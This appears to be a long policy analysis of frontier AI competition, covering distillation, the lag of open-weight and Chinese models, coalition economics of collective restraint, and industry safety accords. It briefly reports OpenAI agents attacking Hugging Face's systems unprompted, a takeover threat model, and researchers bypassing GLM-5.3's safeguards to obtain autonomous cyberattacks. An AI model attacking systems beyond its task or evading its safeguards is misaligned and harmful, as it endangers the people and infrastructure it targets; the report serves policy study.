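A capability that cost $1 billion costs about $111 million after two years and $37 million after three. But a developer has to triple its spending every year to stay two years behind the leader. A company with a constant budget of $111 million would be two years behind in year 2 and three years behind in year 4. It would drop off any list of frontier developers but keep gaining capabilities that only frontier developers once had.

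With the same threefold fall, a developer that can spend B on a capability that first cost C has to wait

log(C/B) ÷ log(3) years.

A developer with half the leader's budget can match the leader's model after about eight months, and one with a tenth of the budget can match it after about two years. A large funding advantage therefore gives the leader a fairly short period of exclusivity.

Some followers have done better than this. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 computing operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored only two points lower on Epoch's index, and Epoch thinks its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or an eleventh as many. A threefold annual fall would have reduced the computing needed by about 40 percent in six months, but these estimates imply a reduction of about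 90 percent. The estimate for GPT-5 could be far off, or OpenAI may have used more computing power than it needed. Moonshot may also have needed less because it copied.

### DeepSeek's published costs

The best-known evidence that followers can train models cheaply dates from December 2024, when DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000.

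R1's release in January 2025 caused a panic in American markets and led people to question whether AI needed so much capital and computing power, as CyberScoop recounts. But many of them were comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with American companies' whole budgets. DeepSeek had stated that its figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, and it assumed that chips were rented rather than bought. If the experiments had used nine times as much computing power as the final run, the two together would have cost about $56 million, which is still cheap but much less startling.

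Later Chinese models are bigger, as the last column of the table suggests they would be. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. A company cannot stay close to the frontier on DeepSeek's 2024 budget.

A follower can add new abilities to a model it already has. Zhipu said of its August 2026 model GLM-5.3 that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The underlying model was the same as in GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Moonshot did something similar in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, mainly by using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A follower that has paid for one large training run may therefore need only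 a few months and a much smaller sum to cross a hazard threshold.

### What distillation copies

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, throws away the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student to reduce

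−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each correct next token. The sum is zero if the student is certain of every token in the teacher's answer, and grows as the student finds the answer more surprising. A developer that owns both models can also use the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it didn't choose, which carry more information. An outsider using a commercial service usually gets only the text.

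The method works well for skills that are visible in the answers, such as the steps of a mathematical solution. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it released R1, by training a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8 percent. The same starting model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without R1's answers.

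Copying transfers abilities poorly when the training examples do not cover them. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained small models to imitate ChatGPT and found that people rated the results highly because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. But the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training examples. Safeguards may not transfer either. MeriTalk reports that two House committee chairmen are concerned that unauthorized copies could reach American customers without the original's protections.

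Distillation saves a follower research as well as computing power. The leader had to find out which problems to train on, how to reward good reasoning and which ideas did not work. A follower can skip much of this because the teacher model's answers already reflect what the leader learned. If each answer cost five cents, 800,000 would cost $40,000. But a follower cannot distil an ability that no accessible model has, so the method is much better for catching up than for overtaking.

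### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and repeated the accusation to Congress in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and observations shared by other firms.

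The American government has made the same charge. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an April 2026 White House memo described industrial-scale campaigns run mainly from China through proxy accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that the director of the White House science office said in July that Moonshot may have operated a covert platform for distilling American models.

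In a *Nature* article on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained some. This could well be true of R1, but it doesn't cover what DeepSeek did afterwards.

Counts of accounts and exchanges are good evidence that someone collected outputs in bulk, but weaker evidence of how much those outputs improved the resulting models. Even 150,000 exchanges could matter, given how much DeepSeek's own student model learned from 800,000 examples. An investigator would need the accused companies' training records to measure the effect. The accusers also compete with these companies, so they have an interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying.

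In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. So the three leading developers can cooperate when copying threatens their own revenue, though sharing information requires much less of them than delaying a profitable model would.

### How many months followers trail

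The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Nobody can measure it in advance, so researchers usually take the best open-weight model and ask how long ago a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached the same capability.

Measured this way, the lag fell sharply in 2024. Open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release, but DeepSeek V3 nearly equalled GPT-4o within seven months, according to SemiAnalysis. Several groups have published estimates since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results from its general index and from narrower tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI)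 ran their own tests. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

| What the test covers | Date | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General capability | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| General capability | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
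| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

Part of the variation comes from whether developers can see the questions in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. The private figure is probably more accurate for work that no test covers.

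A developer can make its model look even better by choosing which tests to publish. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. A week later, the British and American institutes released their own results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent at turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026).

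Months are also an unreliable measure of how far behind a follower is. Epoch AI's four-month average for 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so a follower can match a fairly recent model and still be far behind the newest one. In October GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, just below two models from April, but by then the leading closed models had reached 171, as Mantell and Stewart report. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gets the lag in the table by comparing GLM-5.3 with those older models.

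Estimates of how far Chinese models trail are similar but cover a different group of models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the gap at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

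Hacking is the clearest case of a developer withholding a dangerous ability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, the company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could also build complete attacks without human help. The researchers used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.3, but others support the main finding. Epoch AI found that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

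In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Moonshot model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had released its model in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, after narrowing from between 6 and 10 months in 2025.

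### Chinese models in American companies

Developers can win customers without matching the frontier. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies widely used these models because of their low prices, easy customization and near-frontier performance, and said that no American open-weight model offered the same combination (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

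The three companies they examined used the models in different ways. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them would take six months, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an outside developer identified it (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

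Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so an HHI based on revenue would miss these models. Downloads give some idea of the scale, though they do not show how much anyone uses a model. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

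The chairmen also said that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and that Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidized computing. If the losses are that large, low prices make the models look cheaper to build than they were. The chairmen's account of copying relies on federal investigations, and the public evidence does not show how much of the progress copying explains. Their most important claim about the conditions for collective restraint is that followers are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. AISI's estimates support this more clearly than Epoch's, which still put the lag at six to seven months.

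Their 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models and keeping Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts had already dismissed the inquiry as politically driven. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a general ban would be difficult because courts might treat freely available models as protected speech.

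Building on another developer's published model spreads existing abilities but does not necessarily add a developer at the frontier. Anysphere needed Moonshot's base model, so an agreement that included Moonshot could have controlled what Anysphere built on, but only before Moonshot published the model.

### Forces that favour the leaders

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips. About 72 percent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close to the frontier. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, attributes this partly to their habit of publishing models for others to build on (The News). Washington loosened the controls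 slightly in December 2025, when it approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip.

A shortage of chips limits how many large projects a country can run and how many customers it can serve, but it is much less effective at preventing a single training run. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5 is equivalent to about 1,900 chips running for three months. A run ten times as large would need 19,000 chips, far fewer than China has.

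Computing power may become more of an advantage as AI takes over more of the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a follower working alone would make only 6.3 months' worth of the leader's progress each year and fall another 5.7 months behind. Measured lags have not grown nearly that fast. Either the advantage is still smaller than Parrack thinks, or copying and published research are making up the difference. If AI-assisted research accelerates and leaders keep their methods secret, the gap could start to widen. Parrack also warns that the American lead would be illusory if China could steal model weights or research secrets.

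Leaders can make distillation harder by keeping their best models private. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in July 2026 that the American lead was larger than it looked because laboratories had stronger models they had not released. This is surely right as a point about measurement. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it five months after release, the lead is eight months. But secrecy did not delay followers of Mythos Preview for long. Outsiders could hardly have distilled it in bulk, yet Zhipu produced a model with similar abilities within about five months, perhaps with the help of Anthropic's other models.

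Followers may also choose to limit the abilities of the models they release. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, according to Maier, although the model still equalled Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The Chinese government could go further and restrict open-weight releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping endorsed openness but also called for security and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet settled how to balance them. A Chinese restriction would do more to limit how many people have dangerous abilities than any agreement among the American developers.

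### How long a few leaders hold a capability alone

One developer is rarely the only one with a new ability for long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI rates only slightly lower at hacking. The leading group as a whole keeps its lead longer. The best current estimate is that only a few developers have a closed model's abilities for the first four to seven months after its release. Eight to ten months is plausible for abilities that public tests measure poorly, and any private use before release adds to the lead. Theft of the weights could cut the whole lead to days.

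It therefore seems reasonably safe to assume that frontier AI will still have few firms for the next year or two, since the cost of leading is still rising. The assumption that nobody outside this group can reach a hazard threshold is much weaker, because it holds for only months after each new ability appears. After that, a single follower can publish its model and at once give the ability to everyone with the chips to run it.

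## Which developers must join for restraint to hold

An agreement can work without every developer in it. How many must join, and whether a particular developer must be among them, depends on the kind of harm and on what the members would do if a developer stayed out.

### Stable coalitions

Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving it and no outsider would gain by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed this test in 1983 for firms that jointly keep prices high, and Scott Barrett applied it to environmental treaties in 1994. In both cases, outsiders get most of the benefit without restraining themselves.

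Suppose that restraint costs a developer 10, in any unit of money, and is worth 3 to every developer in the industry, including the one that restrains itself. If k developers restrain themselves, each of them ends up with 3k − 10, while each free rider gets 3k. With six developers, the results are:

| Developers that restrain themselves | Result for each of them | Result for each free rider |
|---|---|---|
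| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

The participation threshold is four, the smallest number of developers that gain by restraining themselves together. Each of the four gets 2. If one left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the developer that left would get nothing. All four therefore stay. The other two developers free-ride, because each gets 12 outside the coalition and would get only 5 as a fifth member. A coalition of five would shrink back to four, since any member could leave knowing that the rest would continue.

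By the same reasoning, three of the four developers in the earlier example would delay and the fourth would release. In that example, a delay cost $100 million and saved each developer $40 million.

If a firm's restraint costs it c and is worth b to each firm, the threshold is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b. The threshold does not depend on the number of firms in the industry, which is a real argument for concentration. With a threshold of four, every firm in an industry of four would join. In an industry of six, four firms would join and two would free ride, and together the six would get 32, two-thirds of the 48 they would get if everyone joined. In an industry of twenty, four firms would still restrain themselves, but the total would be only a fifth of what the industry would get if everyone joined.

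Barrett also reached a discouraging result about treaties. When cooperation would achieve a lot, an agreement that nobody can enforce from outside tends to attract few members. Changing the benefit in the six-developer example shows why:

| Benefit of one developer's restraint to each developer | Developers that restrain themselves | Total gain | Total gain if all six did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
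| 3 | 4 | 32 | 48 |
| 6 | 2 | 52 | 156 |

When each member's restraint brings more benefit, a smaller group can gain enough to offset the burden of restraint, so more developers can stay out without causing the group to collapse. All six developers join only when each one's participation adds little benefit.

The coalition of four holds together because the other three would abandon restraint if one left. A developer that is cautious out of conviction cannot make that threat believable. If one member knew that the other three would continue regardless, it could leave and get 9 instead of 2. A developer that promises restraint unconditionally also doesn't bring the others closer to their threshold, because they get the benefit of 3 from its restraint whatever they do. The remaining five still need four of their own number to join. If three developers made unconditional promises, the other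 three could never reach four and would all free-ride.

Real developers are also unequal, so a count of members may not be enough. Suppose the leader's restraint is worth 6 to everyone, and restraint by each of the other five is worth 1.5. If the leader and three others join, each member gets 10.5, just enough to cover its cost of 10. If all five others join without the leader, each gets only 7.5, so no coalition without the leader is worth forming.

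### Harms that one outsider can cause alone

Under the assumption used so far, each developer's restraint reduces the harm a little, whatever the others do. This roughly describes accidents during internal research, but not misuse of released models. If five of six developers hold back models that help people attack power grids but the sixth releases one, attackers can still use it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and solving it requires restraint from everyone able to cross the hazard threshold.

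Developers are less tempted to free ride when preventing the attack requires restraint by all six. Suppose that prevention is worth 18 to each developer. If all six hold back, each gains 18 − 10 = 8. A developer that breaks the agreement keeps the 10 it would have given up, but every developer loses the 18, so it gains nothing.

Mistrust is the greater danger. A developer that holds back while even one rival doesn't loses 10 and gains nothing, so it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do the same is above 10/18, or 56 percent. With two rivals, each must be about 75 percent likely to hold back. With five, the figure rises to 89 percent, and with nine, to 94 percent. Having few developers therefore helps even when nobody wants to free ride.

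A single unusual developer can also block the agreement. If restraint costs one of the six 20 instead of 10, it would lose 2 by taking part, so it would refuse and the others would get nothing. The other five would gain 40 in total from the agreement, so they could pay it to join, but paying a competitor to withhold a product would probably attract antitrust regulators. A developer that doubts the danger can block the agreement just as easily, because it would value prevention at much less than 18.

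A smaller group can still delay a new ability. If the leading developers hold back and the best outsider is five months behind, the delay lasts about five months, even if the leaders had planned to wait two years. It may last somewhat longer in practice, because followers would have no model from which to distil the ability.

Judging by the lags measured in 2026, an agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might be enough to keep a new ability out of general use for three months. Keeping it out for a year would also require Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta and xAI to join, and probably Alibaba. If the ability depends mostly on coding, Moonshot might have to join from the first day, given its lead on one coding test.

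### Minimum-participation clauses

Treaties often deal with reluctant joiners through a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds no one until enough parties have joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be ratified by all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never taken effect.

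In the first example, the agreement could include a clause that it takes effect only if all six developers join. Each would then gain 8 by joining and nothing by refusing, so all six should join. But if one refused, the other five could still gain 5 each by going ahead without it. They would be tempted to drop the requirement, and a developer that expects them to do so will hold out for the free rider's 15. A requirement of four is more believable because three members would lose money by proceeding. For a weakest-link harm, requiring all six is also believable, since five developers gain nothing without the sixth.

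A clause that keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties join gives great bargaining power to the last party needed. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after the European Union had backed its entry to the World Trade Organization. An AI agreement that could not start without Meta or Moonshot would give that company similar bargaining power.

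An AI clause would also have to specify the right quantity. A percentage of sales or computing power would suit harms that shrink with each developer's effort. For a weakest-link harm, the agreement would do better to name the developers, or to include any whose best model is within a stated number of months of the leader's.

### Who has signed what

Frontier developers have signed several joint documents since 2023, but different companies were missing from each one. The two most recent are the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 and the Paris Call of 9 November.

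| Agreement | Main signers | Notable absentees at the time | What the signers promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, all Chinese developers | Test models before release and protect their weights |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | xAI, all Chinese developers | Share safety research and information |
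| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance | Set their own risk limits and hold back models that exceed them |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller firms; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta, all Chinese developers | Assess and reduce serious risks, as a way of complying with the AI Act |
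| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by the board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several smaller firms | Google, Meta, xAI, all Chinese developers | Disclose risks, share warnings and be able to shut models down |

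Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row. Of the six, only the Seoul commitments and the Accord include all five main American developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was an original signer of any. Chinese developers have made their own pledges, but none of the six had all the members needed for an agreement to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for a year.

The Seoul commitments come closest to collective restraint. Signers agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit. But each company set its own limit, so a cautious developer had no assurance that its rivals would stop at the same point.

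The other agreements mostly ask for things that a careful developer might do alone. Developers give up almost nothing by complying, so in the terms of the coalition example, the participation threshold is one. The number of signers is therefore poor evidence of whether the same companies would agree to a delay that hurt their business. The drafters also had little reason to include minimum-participation clauses. The Paris Call has none, and the Accord's signers did not wait for anyone else to join.

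The Paris Call's membership was unsettled from the start. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and described the declaration as open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits.

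One of its promises could be useful to a later agreement. Developers undertake to set up mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including models in training or internal use that rivals cannot see. However, each developer decides when to use the mechanism, and the text calls for outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

### From the July letter to the Accord

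In 2026 employees of frontier AI companies began openly asking for collective restraint. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a free-rider problem. The statement argues that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, senior safety staff at Google, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

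John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This matters in the coalition example because a developer willing to be one of four has no reason to act until it expects three others to act too, and a public list of names is some evidence of their intentions. But the signers were employees, and most of them could not commit their companies to anything.

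*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set out a more specific plan. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems that summer without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

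His plan has three steps, each with a larger coalition than the one before:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
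3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step needs no coalition, but it makes one easier to form. A developer considering a joint delay needs to know whether its rivals are actually delaying, and evaluators with office passes and company laptops could tell it far more than it can learn from public announcements. The second step is the collective restraint in the coalition example. Amodei wrote that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support. He also accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

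According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), endorsements of Amodei's essay followed within hours of its publication at 10 a.m. Eastern time. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who heads xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

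Four leading developers had thus said publicly, on the same day, that development should slow. This is better evidence that they could form a coalition than anything from earlier years, but it is still weak. None of the four said how much to slow or when, and agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice. Altman went further on one point. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

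David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for regulatory capture. The challenge is a poor test of their motives, because a developer can sincerely want joint restraint and still refuse to begin it with a single partner. In the six-developer example, two developers that restrained themselves alone would lose 4 each, even though both would gain from a coalition of four.

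The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, including any hacking that nobody intended.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
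- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The plan provides for supervision within each company but does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

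The signers' agreement to meet regularly to set standards, though minor, may be the most promising part for collective restraint. The meetings give the same few companies a place to bargain, and the outside audits could eventually give them the information they need to trust one another. But the companies could just as easily meet for years without discussing a delay.

Amodei's emphasis had moved to legislation by November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal requirements for risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. A law would avoid the participation problem within the United States, because developers could no longer choose to free-ride.

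### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the companies are meanwhile trying to build a permanent organisation. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis proposed one in July, an American-led standards body funded by the developers. It would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body.

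Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, as Stan explains. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the standards body, Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed work on the body on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

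Later that month the three companies were planning to go ahead without the government and create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they aimed to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December they do not appear to have launched it, which is still within that schedule. They had not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

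In October the White House set up a task force to carry out the Accord. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could let the leading companies set up a body to regulate themselves. That permission would reduce the legal risk of cooperating, but it would not oblige any company to join.

Although the Standards Authority would be designed like FINRA, it would begin with three developers that joined voluntarily, and each could resign. The law requires FINRA's more than 3,200 member firms to belong.

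FINRA's history offers a possible way round this. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered in 1939, but Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all brokers until 1983. Until then, the association's rules let members give one another trade discounts but required them to charge non-members the same prices as the public, so a dealer who stayed out lost the discount on every trade with a member. This was a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and federal law specifically allowed it.

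AI developers trade much less with one another, so they have little trade to withhold from those that don't join. The Authority would need other benefits that only members receive. Insurers could charge certified developers less, or large customers and government departments could buy only certified models. Certification might then attract Meta and xAI, which sell to many of the same customers as the founders. Certification would have much less effect on a developer that gives its weights away.

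The three founders are a sensible core because they have the highest-scoring models and no delay could work without them. They could also set testing standards that others later adopt. On their own, they could hold back for the first few months after a new ability appears, but a longer delay would depend on companies that had no part in designing the body and may have reasons not to join.

### Chip and cloud suppliers as substitutes for missing members

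If a developer will not join, its suppliers might restrain it. The Montreal Protocol worked partly in this way. Its members agreed to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and Barrett gives that threat much of the credit for the treaty's eventual near-universal membership. For AI, the equivalent would be a refusal to provide computing power to a developer outside the agreement. How much this achieves depends on where the developer gets its chips:

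| Outsider's position | Who could refuse it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | Cloud companies | Fast, if nearly all of them refuse |
| Owns chips that another company designed | Chip designers such as Nvidia | Limits growth, but existing chips keep working |
| Designs its own chips | The manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan | Limits growth once current orders run out |
| Can get Chinese chips | Only suppliers in China | Little effect from refusals elsewhere |
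| Has already published its weights | Sites that host models | Very little, because copies exist |

A new company that rents all its computing power is the easiest to restrain, because cloud companies could end its access within days. This partly addresses the worry about new entrants, since renting is the cheapest way to enter the industry.

Refusing to sell chips works much more slowly. Suppose Nvidia stops selling to a developer that already owns 50,000 chips. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, then eight months from now those chips will be able to do what would take 100,000 today. The developer falls behind rivals that keep buying, but it still gets closer to any fixed hazard threshold. Meta and xAI, which own large data centres, would be in roughly this position.

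Suppliers would also have to know what a customer was doing. At the chip speed assumed earlier, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100 chips three months. A customer could split the work among four cloud companies, each of which would see an order for about 8,000 chips. Smaller runs, such as the additional training that produced GLM-5.3, are even harder to notice because they look like ordinary business.

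A cloud company that turns away a customer loses revenue and gains little unless it expects to share the blame for a disaster, whereas a developer that holds back in the coalition example gets some of the benefit itself. Nvidia earns more when more companies are racing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with or invest in some of their customers, so they might be too quick to refuse a rival or too slow to refuse a partner.

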